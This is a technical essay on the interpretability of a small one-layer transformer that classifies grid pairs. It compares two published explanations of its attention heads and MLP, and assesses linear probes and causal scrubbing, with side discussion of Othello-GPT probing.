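Heimersheim and Hobbhahn expected to find nothing interesting in the varying attention. In their account, the changing weights slightly alter the mixture of x and y that reaches the output position, to no useful effect, and the rest of the model adjusted to these alterations during training. Holding the attention constant removes the alterations but not the adjustments, so some answers change. They suggested that a model trained with constant attention could probably do the task almost as well.

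This account led them to a prediction about two directions they had found in resid_mid, which together largely determine the class and each have their own threshold. If fixing attention shifts the vectors only slightly, the pairs that the fixed model gets wrong should lie close to one of the thresholds. They plotted those pairs, and the pattern looked as expected, though they said that this wasn't conclusive. They were right to be cautious, because losing a small but useful refinement of y would also change answers mainly near a threshold, so the result doesn't favour noise in particular.

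Goldstein draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. His working hypothesis is that attention passes x fully to the output position, and that heads 2 and 4, mainly head 2, carry a noisy version of y. As evidence, he compares images of the model's answers over the grid. With all attention fixed, horizontal lines cut across most rows and break up what should be continuous stretches of one class. With heads 2 and 4 free, the stretches become smoother, though not perfectly so. A linear probe on resid_mid also recovers x more accurately than y.

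A head whose scores rise with the number could carry information about y in its attention weights as well as in the vectors it copies. Suppose the head's score for y exceeds its score for x by 1 + 0.02(y − x). When x is 40, the head gives y a weight of 0.60 if y is 10, 0.80 if y is 60 and 0.88 if y is 90. If its OV circuit writes 0 for the token 40 and 1 for each of the other three tokens, the head's output equals the weight on y, so it still rises with y even though the copied values for 10, 60 and 90 are identical. The output also depends on x, but the MLP could correct for that if other heads supply x exactly. Fixing the weights would remove this ordering and leave only the information in the copied vectors, which might explain the broken rows. Neither Goldstein nor Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested whether head 2 works like this.

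Goldstein's single-head results count against the idea that noise is spread through the attention mechanism, since six heads can stop varying with little effect. They don't rule out a narrower version, in which the variation in heads 2 and 4 is useless but the model has adjusted to it. These two heads appear to vary most, so letting them vary again would restore most of the original answers even if their variation were useless. Agreement with the original model therefore shows that the model depends on the variation, but not that the variation ever helped it.

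Goldstein's test also does not fully establish his claim that head 2 brings y to the output position. In the version with all attention fixed, head 2 still copies from y at its average rate, and other heads do so to a lesser degree. Freeing head 2 tests what its changing attention weights add to that, but not how much of the model's information about y already came through head 2.

The transformer that Goldstein built by hand over a weekend in July 2023 bears on both readings. One head copies x, the other copies y, and the model labels all 12,769 pairs correctly. In row 40, for instance, it compares y with a stored cutoff of 64.5. Giving each head one input is therefore enough for the task, though this doesn't show that training produced the same arrangement. Each head also gives almost all its attention to a fixed position, whatever the values of x and y, which supports Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's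 point that the task doesn't require varying attention, at least when someone chooses the embeddings well. Goldstein became slightly less confident in his hypothesis after the exercise, because a probe comparison suggested that his embeddings didn't match those of the trained model.

Both sides need attention to bring x and y to the output position, so they disagree less than it first appears. They differ on whether the input-dependent part of heads 2 and 4 has a use. Goldstein has the better evidence that something specific is happening there, because these two heads out of eight account for most of the effect and their scores share a visible pattern. His more definite claim, that head 2's role is to carry y, is still a hypothesis, and he presents it as one.

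In Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's causal scrubbing test, the model kept about 94% of its performance under all their swaps, but this doesn't settle how the attention heads work. The swaps began at resid_mid, after the heads had already written their output, so they tested only the account of the MLP. Goldstein remarked that if his explanation is right and the earlier one is wrong, causal scrubbing failed as a check. That doesn't apply to attention, at least, because the swaps didn't test it.

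Casper replied under Goldstein's post that the case for the new structure was compelling and that the two attempts, which describe the same model rather differently, were a useful case study. Goldstein later suggested that the two descriptions might be partly compatible, since the model could have learned a coherent method for colouring rows and still rely on interpolation to place the cutoffs.

### Experiments that would separate the two readings

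Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's suggestion implies the most direct test, which is to fix every head's attention at its average and retrain the rest of the model on the same half of the pairs. If accuracy on the full grid returns to about 98.6%, varying attention offered no lasting advantage, and the original drop came from adjustments that the model no longer needed. If accuracy stays well below that, the variation provided something that the MLP and the embeddings couldn't easily replace.

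A second experiment would fill the gaps in Goldstein's table. He freed each head alone, but of the 28 possible pairs he reports only heads 2 and 4. The single-head results make it unlikely that a pair without either of them restores much, but they can't rule it out. The reverse experiment would help too, with heads 2 and 4 fixed and the other six free. If agreement stays near 93%, the varying attention of those six contributes almost nothing. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also proposed scaling the variation gradually, by giving each head the pattern

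average pattern + s × (actual pattern − average pattern)

with s between 0 and 1. Applying this to head 2 alone would show whether the broken rows mend steadily as s grows.

Researchers could test the claim that head 2 carries y by replacing its output on (40, 70) with its output on (40, 50), which belongs to the other class, and checking whether the answer changes. Swapping in its output on (40, 75), which has the same class and a similar y, should have little effect. They would then repeat the swaps on the other seven heads. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tried patching attention results early in their work but published no figures from it, because they reported only the methods that led to their solution.

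Retraining the model from other random starting points (seeds) would show whether training on this task regularly produces the same division among heads. Head numbers don't correspond between runs, so one would look for a head with head 2's properties: a preference for y, a score that rises with the number, and a large effect when its attention is fixed. If most runs produce such a head and models without one are less accurate, the case that head 2 plays a useful role becomes much stronger. If some runs reach the same accuracy with nearly constant attention, head 2's pattern is more likely to be noise.

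The 2023 exchange appears to be the last published analysis of this particular model, but later work suggests that the seeds matter. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compared repeated training runs of GPT-like language models with the same design and found that the residual stream was much more stable across runs than the attention heads. Heads in the middle layers varied most, and deeper models varied more than shallow ones, so a one-layer model may be more stable than the models in that study. If the finding carries over, retrained grid models could hold similar information about x and y in resid_mid but differ in what each head contributes to it. Training with AdamW, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, made heads considerably more stable.

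Researchers also disagree about what counts as a different solution. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) contrasts two earlier papers. Zhong and colleagues (2023) argued that even simple tasks can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that some of these apparent differences are the same algorithm implemented with different weights. The grid model raises the same question. One run might send y through a single head and another might spread it over three. Whether those are two mechanisms or one depends on whether one describes the heads or the information that reaches the output position.

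## What linear probes read after attention

A linear probe on the grid model takes the 128 numbers in resid_mid at the output position and predicts some property of the input from them. If r is that vector, the probe computes

p = softmax(W r + b)

The probe scores each possible answer by taking a weighted sum of the entries of r, using that answer's row of 128 weights in W, and adding a constant from b. It picks the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts W and b but not the transformer. Because each score is only a weighted sum plus a constant, the probe can do little computation itself, so high accuracy suggests that r already encoded the property in a simple form.

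Researchers can train a linear probe on the vector after attention to predict an input (x or y) or the class. Success at one task doesn't imply success at the other. For example, the vector could encode both x and y exactly even if the MLP does all the computation that determines the class.

### Reading x and y

Goldstein trained one probe to predict x and another to predict y. The x probe was correct on 100% of pairs and the y probe on 78%, compared with about 0.9% for random guessing among 113 numbers. He had not expected a perfect score for x, but he found no mistake in his code.

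The gap is consistent with the attention scores, in which position favours x in every head except head 2. But a small attention weight alone doesn't prevent a probe from reading y. If y's vectors were scaled to a hundredth of their original size, along directions that nothing else used, the probe could multiply by 100 and read them perfectly. Reading y becomes hard when something else varies along the same directions, such as the vectors for x or the changes in the attention weights. Common software for this kind of probe also penalises large weights by default, which may lower the score. The heads' outputs probably contained y at a small scale, mixed with other information.

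The 78% also says little about how far off the wrong guesses were. Suppose r contains y as a plain number along one direction. A probe can then give each candidate k the score

score_k = k × r − k²/2

which is highest for the whole number nearest to r. When r is 40, the candidate 40 scores 800 and its neighbours 39 and 41 each score 799.5. A disturbance of more than half a step makes the probe name a neighbour, and exact-match accuracy counts that as a complete failure. With a bell-shaped disturbance, 78% would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.4 steps, and fewer than one guess in a thousand would miss by more than one. If y is stored irregularly, the wrong guesses could instead be scattered over the whole range. The average distance between the guess and the true y would separate these cases, and it matters here because a rough value of y is enough for most of the grid.

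Goldstein reports no held-out split for either probe, so he may have scored them on their training pairs. Each probe has 14,577 parameters (113 × 128 weights and 113 constants) for only 12,769 pairs, so memorisation could inflate its score. However, both probes have the same size and the same number of training pairs, so the difference between their scores is more trustworthy than either score alone.

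The limited number of dimensions in resid_mid doesn't cast doubt on the 100% probe accuracy for x or explain the 78% for y. With attention fixed, x adds one of 113 vectors to resid_mid and y adds one of another 113. These 226 vectors can't all be linearly independent in a space of 128 dimensions, so no linear map can give every value its own output that responds only to that value. A probe can identify the right number without such outputs, because the correct score only has to be higher than the others. In the example above, a single direction is enough for all 113 values.

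### Reading the class

A probe for the class chooses between two answers, so it needs only one weight vector and one constant, 129 parameters in total. Goldstein trained one to predict the model's output from resid_mid, and it reached 85.2% accuracy. He again used no held-out pairs, but memorisation is a much smaller worry here because there were about a hundred pairs per parameter.

The low score surprised him because Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had found the classes clearly separated at the same point. They used principal component analysis, which finds, without using the labels, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. When they plotted resid_mid on its first two principal components, most of class 1 fell in a region bounded by two straight edges. They chose two directions in that plane and a cutoff for each, and predicted class 1 when the values along both directions passed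 their cutoffs. This rule agreed with the model on 97.4% of pairs. For the version with fixed attention, agreement with that version's own output was 97.9%.

A rule that uses two directions classifies better than a linear probe that can weigh all 128, because the probe can only separate two classes with a single flat boundary. In a two-dimensional plot, that boundary is a straight line, which can't separate the corner filled by class 1 from the rest of the plot.

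To see the cost, take points spread evenly over the square where u and v run from −1 to 1, and call a point positive if both u and v exceed 0. The positive points fill a quarter of the square. Now use the rule u + v > c, with c between 0 and 1. It misses a triangle of positive points next to the corner, with area c²/2. It also wrongly accepts two triangles of negative points, each with area (1 − c)²/2. The total wrong area is

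c²/2 + (1 − c)²

which is smallest at c = 2/3, where it equals 1/3. The whole square has area 4, so the rule is wrong on 8.3% of points and right on 91.7%, even though two cutoffs would classify every point correctly.

A straight line makes more errors as the corner gets larger. If the corner is a square covering no more than about 56% of the points, the best straight line misclassifies a third as many points as there are in class 1. The labelling rule puts 5,465 of the 12,769 pairs (42.8%) in class 1, so a straight line would be 85.7% accurate, close to Goldstein's 85.2%. The match may be partly luck, because the model's vectors aren't spread evenly over a square.

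The labelling rule also guarantees that a linear probe misclassifies some inputs when attention is fixed. The probe's score is then f(x) + g(y), the sum of one number that depends on x and another that depends on y. Row 40 changes from class 0 at y = 20 to class 1 at y = 80, so g(80) must be larger than g(20). Row 98 changes in the opposite direction, so g(80) must also be smaller than g(20), and no choice of f and g satisfies both conditions. When attention varies, this restriction is slightly looser because the contribution of y depends somewhat on x.

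The restriction doesn't explain the whole shortfall, however. If f and g could take any values, a rule in which g rises with y would correctly classify every row that changes once from class 0 to class 1, and it could give the more common class in each remaining row. That rule is right on 91.9% of pairs in the grid. The probe's 85.2% is well below this, so the vectors for the 113 values of x probably don't allow a linear probe to set each row's cutoff independently. This is compatible with the perfect score for naming x. Numbers arranged along a line are easy to name one by one, but a single threshold on that line can't give 39 and 41 one label and 40 another.

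Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing every probe score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the accuracy available from some simpler set of inputs, and the ceiling is the accuracy available from everything the model received. The normalised score is

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For the grid, a sensible baseline is the accuracy of a classifier that is given only x and always predicts the more common class in that row. Applying the labelling rule to all 113 rows gives a baseline of 84.9%.

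| Readout | Accuracy | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Always class 0 | 57.2% | labelling rule |
| More common class in each row | 84.9% | labelling rule |
| Linear probe on resid_mid | 85.2% | model's output |
| f(x) + g(y), with g rising | 91.9% | labelling rule |
| Two directions, one cutoff each | 97.4% | model's output |

The linear probe recovers about 2% of the range between the floor and a 100% ceiling, and the two-direction rule recovers about 83%. The model disagrees with the labelling rule on 1.4% of pairs, so the floor could be up to 1.4 points higher or lower when measured against the model's output. Given that uncertainty, the linear probe's share is indistinguishable from zero, while the two-direction rule's stays above 80%. The linear probe's score therefore gives no evidence that resid_mid combines x and y into an answer, though the probe may still use y, gaining on some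 rows and losing on others. The two-direction result does give such evidence, because no rule based on x alone could reach 97.4%.

Goldstein's hand-built transformers give another reason not to read too much into the 85.2%. The first labels every pair correctly, yet a linear probe on its resid_mid predicts only 75.5% of its outputs. When he changed the signs with which attention combines x and y, and adjusted the MLP's input weights to match, the probe's score rose to 84.0%. A linear probe's accuracy can thus depend heavily on how a model arranges its information, even when the task is the same. *Excess Separability* (2026) makes the general point that a failed linear probe is weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that the property can't be read linearly at that place.

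### Checking that the score comes from the model

The simplest control is to test the probe on held-out inputs. On the grid, one could train on 80% of the pairs, about 10,200, and test on the other 2,550 or so. Each value of x would still occur with about 90 different values of y in training, so the probe would have to find something about x that holds across many values of y. Holding out whole values of x wouldn't work, because the probe would have no examples to learn their weights from.

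Shuffled labels measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes that predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

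| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the random one. Its slightly higher real score is therefore weak evidence about the vectors. The linear probe could also memorise a lot, so the control is still needed when only linear probes are used.

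This design needs a change before it can test the probe for x. If each value of x gets a different random name, the task is as hard as before, because the probe can reorder the rows of W and score the same. The labels have to be shuffled across pairs instead, so that (40, 7) and (40, 90) usually get different names. Accuracy on held-out pairs should then fall to about 0.9%. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a control of this kind on small models that track a changing state through a sequence. On one task, tracking nested brackets, the real probes reached 100%, while probes trained on labels from other sequences stayed at the baseline of about 24%.

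Researchers disagree about what a high control score means. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that giving each word a fixed random tag makes an unnatural task, best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the same probes read a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. This dependence could be useful on the grid. If one gave each x a random label of 0 or 1, a linear probe's accuracy would show how freely it can label the rows, an ability that seems limited in the trained model.

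An untrained model with the same design is a stronger baseline than guessing, because even random weights pass information along. Suppose every head in an untrained grid model gives x and y equal attention. The inputs [40, 7] and [7, 40] then produce the same vector at the output position. A probe may recognise both numbers but can only guess which came first, so it would name each of x and y correctly about half the time. Against that baseline, the trained model's 100% for x still shows that the heads treat the two positions differently, but 78% for y is less impressive than it is beside 0.9%. Small random differences in attention might let a probe do better than half, so the baseline has to be measured. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes a real case, a transformer trained on a task with an exact formula, in which linear probes could read some of the formula's intermediate quantities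 nearly as well before training as after it.

Probes placed before and after each component show where information becomes readable. On the grid model's constant resid_pre, a probe can only guess x or y, and it gets about 57% on the class by always predicting 0. After attention, Goldstein's class probe scores 85.2%. This increase must come from the heads, but by the calculation above, most of it could come from their delivering x. After the MLP, a linear probe can match the model on every pair, because the model's own last step is linear.

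### Board-game models and the choice of label

The best-known probing results on a small transformer come from Othello-GPT, which learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it only on lists of moves. It has eight layers of eight heads and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it encloses. A model must track these colour changes to recover the board from the moves.

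Li and colleagues trained probes to say whether each tile was black, white or empty. In the model trained on random legal games, linear probes were wrong on 20.4% to 23.1% of tiles, depending on the layer. In an untrained copy they were wrong on 26.7% to 28.9%, so training seemed to have added little. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on as few as 1.7% of tiles in the trained model, compared with about 25% to 26% in the untrained copy. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not linearly.

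In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg got a different result in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by labeling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy on held-out games with these labels, compared with 75.0% at best with the black-and-white labels.

Suppose that, for one tile, the model writes +1 along some direction if the disc there belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. A black disc then gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, and a white disc gives the reverse. Averaged over all turns, the value is the same for both colours, so a linear probe can't recover the colour from it. A probe with a hidden layer can, by combining the value with whose turn it is. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*,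 a post on Nanda's website, suggests that the hidden layer in the earlier probes did this. If so, part of the computation credited to the model took place in the probe.

The grid model's class probe fails for a related reason. Each of the two values that determine the class is linear in resid_mid, but the class itself isn't. In both models, the linear score depended more on the choice of label than on the amount of information in the vector. A linear probe fails on the grid model's corner only because the two values vary continuously. If each were always 0 or 1, a linear rule could detect when both are 1 by requiring their sum to exceed 1.5. The Othello problem instead requires detecting when exactly one of two features is 1, which a linear rule can't do even when both features are binary.

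Later work has supported the linear account and made the baselines stricter. Garg calculated a baseline for Othello-GPT by labeling each disc according to who placed it and ignoring later flips. This baseline was 80% accurate, while the linear black-and-white probe reached only 74%. The probe for the current player's and the opponent's discs reached 99%, closing 92% of the gap between its own baseline of 81% and a perfect score. Knowing who placed each disc therefore can't explain its accuracy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed the directions that such a probe used after the sixth layer and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which suggests that the model has no second linear copy of the board there.

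That removal test would be hard to apply to x on the grid. Telling 113 numbers apart can take up to 112 directions, and removing all 112 would leave only 16 of the 128 dimensions, so a new probe might fail whether or not a second copy of x existed. In Othello-GPT, probing a tile takes only two directions. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) builds on the linear result by looking for structure shared by the separate probes for the 64 tiles.

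Nanda and colleagues also used a probe between attention and the MLP, the same position as resid_mid in the grid model, to classify each tile as empty or not. It scored 76.8% before the first layer's attention and 98.9% between that attention and the MLP. The 76.8% isn't surprising, since the vector at that stage contains the latest move and its place in the game, and the board fills up as the game goes on. Improving on this score requires information about which tiles earlier moves have filled, which attention can copy. No further calculation is needed because a filled tile never becomes empty again.

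The weights support this explanation. Nanda and colleagues multiplied each move's embedding by the first-layer heads' W_V and W_O to find what the heads write after reading that move. They then compared the result with the probe's "empty" direction for the same tile. The average cosine similarity was −0.862, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. In effect, the heads write "not empty" for each tile a player has used. Some first-layer heads respond only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which also fits the labels that made the linear probe work.

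Each of a probe's scores can be split into one contribution per head, because the heads' outputs add up in resid_mid and the scores are linear. For Goldstein's probe for y on the input (40, 70), for example, the score for y = 70 minus the score for y = 50 is the sum of eight head contributions and a constant. If head 2 supplied most of that difference across many inputs and the other heads supplied little, the probe would support the claim that head 2 carries y. If the contributions were spread over several heads, y would be readable only from their combined output, and a probe on the whole of resid_mid could not reveal that by itself.

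## What the MLP does with the gathered information

After attention, the grid model's output position holds x precisely and y approximately, but no weighted sum of its 128 numbers gives the class. The model's last step is a weighted sum, so the MLP has to rearrange the information first. In 2023, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained this rearrangement using two numbers that must both pass a cutoff, while Goldstein explained it using groups of neurons that each push part of a row towards one class.

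### Two filters and an AND gate

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn work with the version of the model in which every head keeps its average attention pattern, so each value of x adds the same vector to resid_mid whatever y is. This vector is x's extended embedding, meaning what the token contributes downstream when attention doesn't vary. In *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, they measure resid_mid along only two directions, α and β. Along one direction an extended embedding shrinks to a single number, so the 128 numbers for a pair (x, y) reduce to two sums (leaving out constants):

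α-value = a(x) + b(y)

β-value = c(x) + d(y)

Here a, b, c and d are lists with one entry per number, 452 entries in all. The α-values plotted over the grid form an image with one pixel per pair, and a cutoff turns the image into a black-and-white mask, which Heimersheim and Hobbhahn call a filter. In their explanation, the model answers class 1 when a pair passes both filters and class 0 otherwise. This rule gives the same answer as the original model on 91.5% of pairs when they compute the two values from the four lists, and on 97.4% when they measure them in that model's own resid_mid, where attention varies.

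The lists look irregular, except that the entries of d tend to rise with y, so larger values of y are more likely to pass the β filter.

The MLP's job in this explanation is a logical AND, which is easy for neurons that replace negative results with zero. Let u be the α-value minus its cutoff and v the β-value minus its cutoff. Both are positive exactly when the smaller of them is positive, and

min(u, v) = u − max(0, u − v)

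The term u is a weighted sum of resid_mid, so it can reach the output through the path around the MLP, and one neuron can output max(0, u − v). Subtracting the neuron's output from u gives 3 − 1 = 2 for u = 3 and v = 2, which is class 1, and 3 − 4 = −1 for u = 3 and v = −1, which is class 0. One neuron would be enough in principle, and the model has 1,024. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that a straight line separates the classes in a plot of resid_post, as expected if the MLP has performed this computation, and they considered the step unremarkable for an MLP.

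To test the explanation, they added random vectors to resid_mid and checked whether a pair changed class when it crossed one of the two cutoffs. The prediction held for small vectors but soon failed for large ones. They attribute the failures to inputs unlike any the MLP normally receives. This is plausible, but it means the AND describes the MLP only near its usual inputs. In another test, they picked pairs with the same α-value from the lists and found that these pairs lay on one line in the plot of resid_mid. With attention fixed, this follows from how they calculated the lists, so the test checks their arithmetic more than it checks the model.

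### What survived causal scrubbing

The more demanding test used causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's method of making every swap of activations that an explanation permits. The two-filter explanation permits three kinds:

- If only α and β matter, the values along the other 126 directions can come from any other pair.
- If only passing or failing matters, each of the two values can come from any pair on the same side of the cutoff.
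- If the MLP computes an AND, the α-value can come from any pair at all whenever the β filter already fails, and the reverse.

| Swaps applied | Original model | Attention fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Other 126 directions | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| Other 125 directions, keeping a third | 99.3% | 92.6% |
| Other 126, and same-side values | 94.1% | 89.1% |
| Other 126, and α wherever β fails | 96.6% | 91.1% |
| Other 126, and β wherever α fails | 96.2% | 91.0% |
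| All permitted swaps | 94.1% | 88.8% |

It isn't clear what these percentages measure, but it is probably agreement with the original model's answers, which is how Heimersheim and Hobbhahn define performance elsewhere in the same post. They label the results as accuracy against the labelling rule and give 98.6% as the maximum for the original model, yet one of their own entries is 99.3%. To reach that accuracy, random swaps would have to correct, on balance, about 90 of the model's roughly 180 mistakes. The maximum they give for the fixed-attention results, 92.9%, also matches that version's agreement with the original model, not its accuracy against the rule, which is 92.7%. If the figures do measure agreement, the true maximum for the original model would be 100%, and all the swaps together would lower the score by 5.9 points instead of 4.5.

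Even so, 94.1% is a good result, because the rule already disagrees with the model on 2.6% of ordinary pairs. If it failed at the same rate on the artificial vectors that the swaps create, independently of the original failures, the answers before and after the swaps would differ on 5.1% of pairs (2 × 0.026 × 0.974), and the score would be 94.9%. The observed 94.1% corresponds to a failure rate of about 3.5% on the artificial vectors. So the MLP follows the two-filter rule almost as well on vectors assembled from several different pairs as on the vectors it normally receives. If the swaps had no restrictions and each answer came from a random pair, agreement would be about 51%.

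The separate rows show where the explanation is weakest. Dropping a third direction lowers the score from 99.3% to 97.1%, so the model uses something that the two filters leave out. Treating the values as pass or fail lowers the score by another three points. The swaps that test the AND don't lower it any further in the original model, so the AND is the best-supported part of the explanation.

### Building rows out of neurons

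Goldstein measured how much each MLP neuron contributed to the class 1 score minus the class 0 score by multiplying the neuron's output by the effect of its output weights on that difference. A neuron's output is never negative, so each neuron can push towards only one class, or not push at all. He plotted these contributions over the grid, with x running down and y running to the right, in red for pushes towards class 1 and blue for class 0.

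Among the neurons whose strongest push exceeded 0.5, he saw five groups. Those he calls blue-left push towards class 0 from the left edge of a row, and blue-right neurons do so from the right edge. Red-right neurons push towards class 1 from the right edge, and red-all neurons push towards class 1 across the whole row. How far a push extends from the edge varies from row to row. A small fifth group, red-left, puzzled him because it often acts where it seems unhelpful, and he guessed that it helps in rows with two changes of class.

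The labelling rule produces only six patterns of row, and Goldstein showed that the four main groups can build all of them.

| Classes as y rises | Example row | One combination that works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 46 | red-all |
| 0 | x = 111 | blue-left + blue-right |
| 1, 0 | x = 98 | red-all + 2 × blue-right |
| 0, 1 | x = 40 | blue-left + red-right |
| 0, 1, 0 | x = 42 | red-all + 2 × blue-left + 2 × blue-right |
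| 1, 0, 1 | x = 39 | red-all + 2 × blue-right + 2 × red-right |

In the last row of the table, the red-right push starts further right than the blue-right push. The total is then +1 on the left, 1 − 2 = −1 in the middle and 1 − 2 + 2 = +1 on the right.

For this to work, x has to determine which pushes occur in a row and where they begin. Goldstein explains this with extended embeddings, carried one step further than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn took them. He multiplies each token's vector by the MLP's input weights as well, which gives one number per neuron. With attention fixed, the input to neuron n is

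input_n = E_n(x) + F_n(y) + constant

and the neuron is active when this sum is positive. If F_n rises with y, the neuron is active for every y above some cutoff, and E_n(x) sets the cutoff. A very low E_n(x) keeps the neuron inactive along the whole row.

The labelling rule's straight boundary gives a simple example. In some rows, the class changes from 1 to 0 where x + y reaches 133. A blue-right neuron could produce this change with F(y) = y and E(x) = x − 132.5. In row 98, its input is then y − 34.5, which becomes positive at y = 35, where the row changes to class 0. In a row without this change, such as row 40, E(x) could be −200, and the neuron would stay inactive.

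The trained neurons resemble this only roughly. In neuron 877, from the blue-right group, E rises with x across the rows that follow the straight boundary, and F mostly rises with y. If the neuron tracks the boundary, E(x) + F(133 − x) should stay constant along it, and Goldstein found the sum flatter than E alone. Using 134 instead of 133 made it flatter still, though he warned that he might be overfitting. In neuron 632, from the red-right group, E falls with x along the first curved boundary, where the cutoff on y rises with x. Neuron 78, from the red-all group, depends little on y, and its E is positive for rows that are all class 1 and negative for rows that are all class 0.

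He tested four neurons, one from each main group, on their own. He removed the other 1,020 neurons, the path around the MLP and the MLP's output bias, and predicted class 1 when the four neurons' contributions summed to a positive number. These predictions matched the full model's on 98.7% of pairs.

Goldstein chose the four neurons deliberately, but even with about 45 billion ways to pick four from 1,024, he couldn't have matched some 12,600 pairs by luck. The four may not be typical, though. He describes them as fairly representative and shows that each group contains many similar neurons, but he doesn't report how other sets of four perform. Testing many sets, each with one neuron drawn at random from each group, would settle this. The prediction is also poor on rows with two changes of class, where the method should be most impressive. He says these rows are a mess when only the four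 neurons remain, although rows 36 and 50 look reasonable apart from slightly misplaced cutoffs.

### The transformer built by hand

Goldstein built a transformer by hand to test whether his hypothesis described a complete procedure. One head copies x and the other copies y. The residual stream has 30 dimensions: one for y, 26 for x and three for the position. The 26 numbers for x are cutoffs that he calculated from the labelling rule and stored in the embedding.

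Of the MLP's 26 neurons, 24 compare y with a cutoff by computing either y minus the cutoff or the cutoff minus y. Each of the rule's three boundaries has eight of these neurons, which cover every combination of three properties: the class the neuron pushes towards, the side of the cutoff on which it acts, and whether its stretch of the row ends at the edge of the grid or at another cutoff. The other two neurons handle rows with a single class.

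Goldstein's original hypothesis did not distinguish between edges and other cutoffs. Row 21 shows why he needed the distinction. The row is class 0 up to y = 4, class 1 from 5 to 52 and class 0 from 53 on, so its cutoffs are 4.5 and 52.5. At y = 53, the neuron that pushes towards class 1 above the lower cutoff outputs 53 − 4.5 = 48.5, while the neuron that pushes towards class 0 above the upper cutoff outputs only 53 − 52.5 = 0.5. With equal weights, class 1 would wrongly win. Goldstein therefore gave a weight of 1,000 to neurons whose stretch ends at the edge of the grid and 10 to the others. Class 0 then receives 500 and class 1 receives 485, so the answer is correct.

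With this addition, the model reproduces the labelling rule exactly, so comparing y with stored cutoffs is enough for the task. This is weak evidence about how the trained model works, because Goldstein took the cutoffs from the rule rather than from the trained weights.

The linear-probe comparison lowered his confidence and led him to suspect that his model left more work to the MLP than the trained model did. When he changed the value weights so that attention subtracted y from some of the stored cutoffs, the probe's score rose nearly to the trained model's. He thought this was close enough, given that his model had 30 dimensions instead of 128. But he didn't know whether the trained model combines x and y this way, and concluded its embeddings were probably harder to interpret than he had proposed.

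The probe scores are weak evidence either way. If y kept its own dimension after the change, the new resid_mid contained the same numbers in different combinations, and a linear probe could undo the subtraction by adjusting its weights. The best possible score would therefore be the same before and after, and the rise of 8.5 points would reflect how the probe was trained, for instance with a penalty on large weights. The original gap of nearly 10 points between the two models might also reflect the probe's training.

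### Whether the explanations conflict

The two explanations use different terms but overlap. A filter whose list for y rises steadily lets through every y above a cutoff, which the filter's list for x sets separately for each row. The β filter works roughly this way. If the α filter's list for y instead falls steadily, it lets through every y below another cutoff, and a pair passes both filters when y lies between the two. This produces five of the six row patterns, because either cutoff can lie beyond the edge of the grid and an all-0 row has no values between the cutoffs.

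The only pattern that a pair of these filters cannot produce is 1, 0, 1. Applying the labelling rule to each row gives nine rows with this pattern (x = 2, 5, 7, 9, 15, 19, 38, 39 and 44), and in most of them the filters would mislabel only a few pairs. In row 2, for example, the first stretch of class 1 contains only y = 0. An ideal pair of filters would mislabel 41 pairs in total and get 99.7% of the grid right. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn don't report whether b falls with y, but they show that the fixed-attention model's errors on the right side of the grid lie near the α cutoff, which is what an upper limit on y would produce.

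Goldstein's neurons could also compute the AND. In a row with the pattern 0, 1, 0, red-all pushes the total towards class 1 by a constant amount, blue-left cancels this push when y is too low, and blue-right cancels it when y is too high. The total therefore stays positive only when y is both high enough and low enough. On this reading, Goldstein identifies the neurons that perform the MLP computation Heimersheim and Hobbhahn describe.

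How much information about x the MLP uses is still open to dispute. If only α and β matter, every neuron's list E_n must be a mixture of the same two lists, a and c. Goldstein instead treats the lists for his groups as separate patterns, each suited to a different kind of row. Anyone with the weights could test this by collecting E_n for all the active neurons and counting how many underlying lists are needed to reproduce them. If two were enough, that would favour the simpler explanation that only α and β matter, but the 99.3% result with a third direction kept suggests that the number is close to three.

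The swaps in the causal scrubbing test covered only the MLP's inputs and outputs, so they would give the same score whether or not blue-left and blue-right neurons exist inside it. Redwood Research also lists as a limitation that the method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. "The β filter passes" and "y is above this row's lower cutoff" could be two such features. A passed test is therefore compatible with either description, and the scrubbing result doesn't contradict Goldstein's claim about the neurons.

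A false explanation can also pass causal scrubbing. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a program that adds up a list of numbers but always returns 2 too much. The last number is either 1 or −1. To test the false explanation that this number doesn't matter, scrubbing swaps it at random. The error then falls from 2 to 0 in a quarter of cases, rises to 4 in another quarter and stays at 2 in the rest. The average error is still 2, so the false explanation gets a perfect score.

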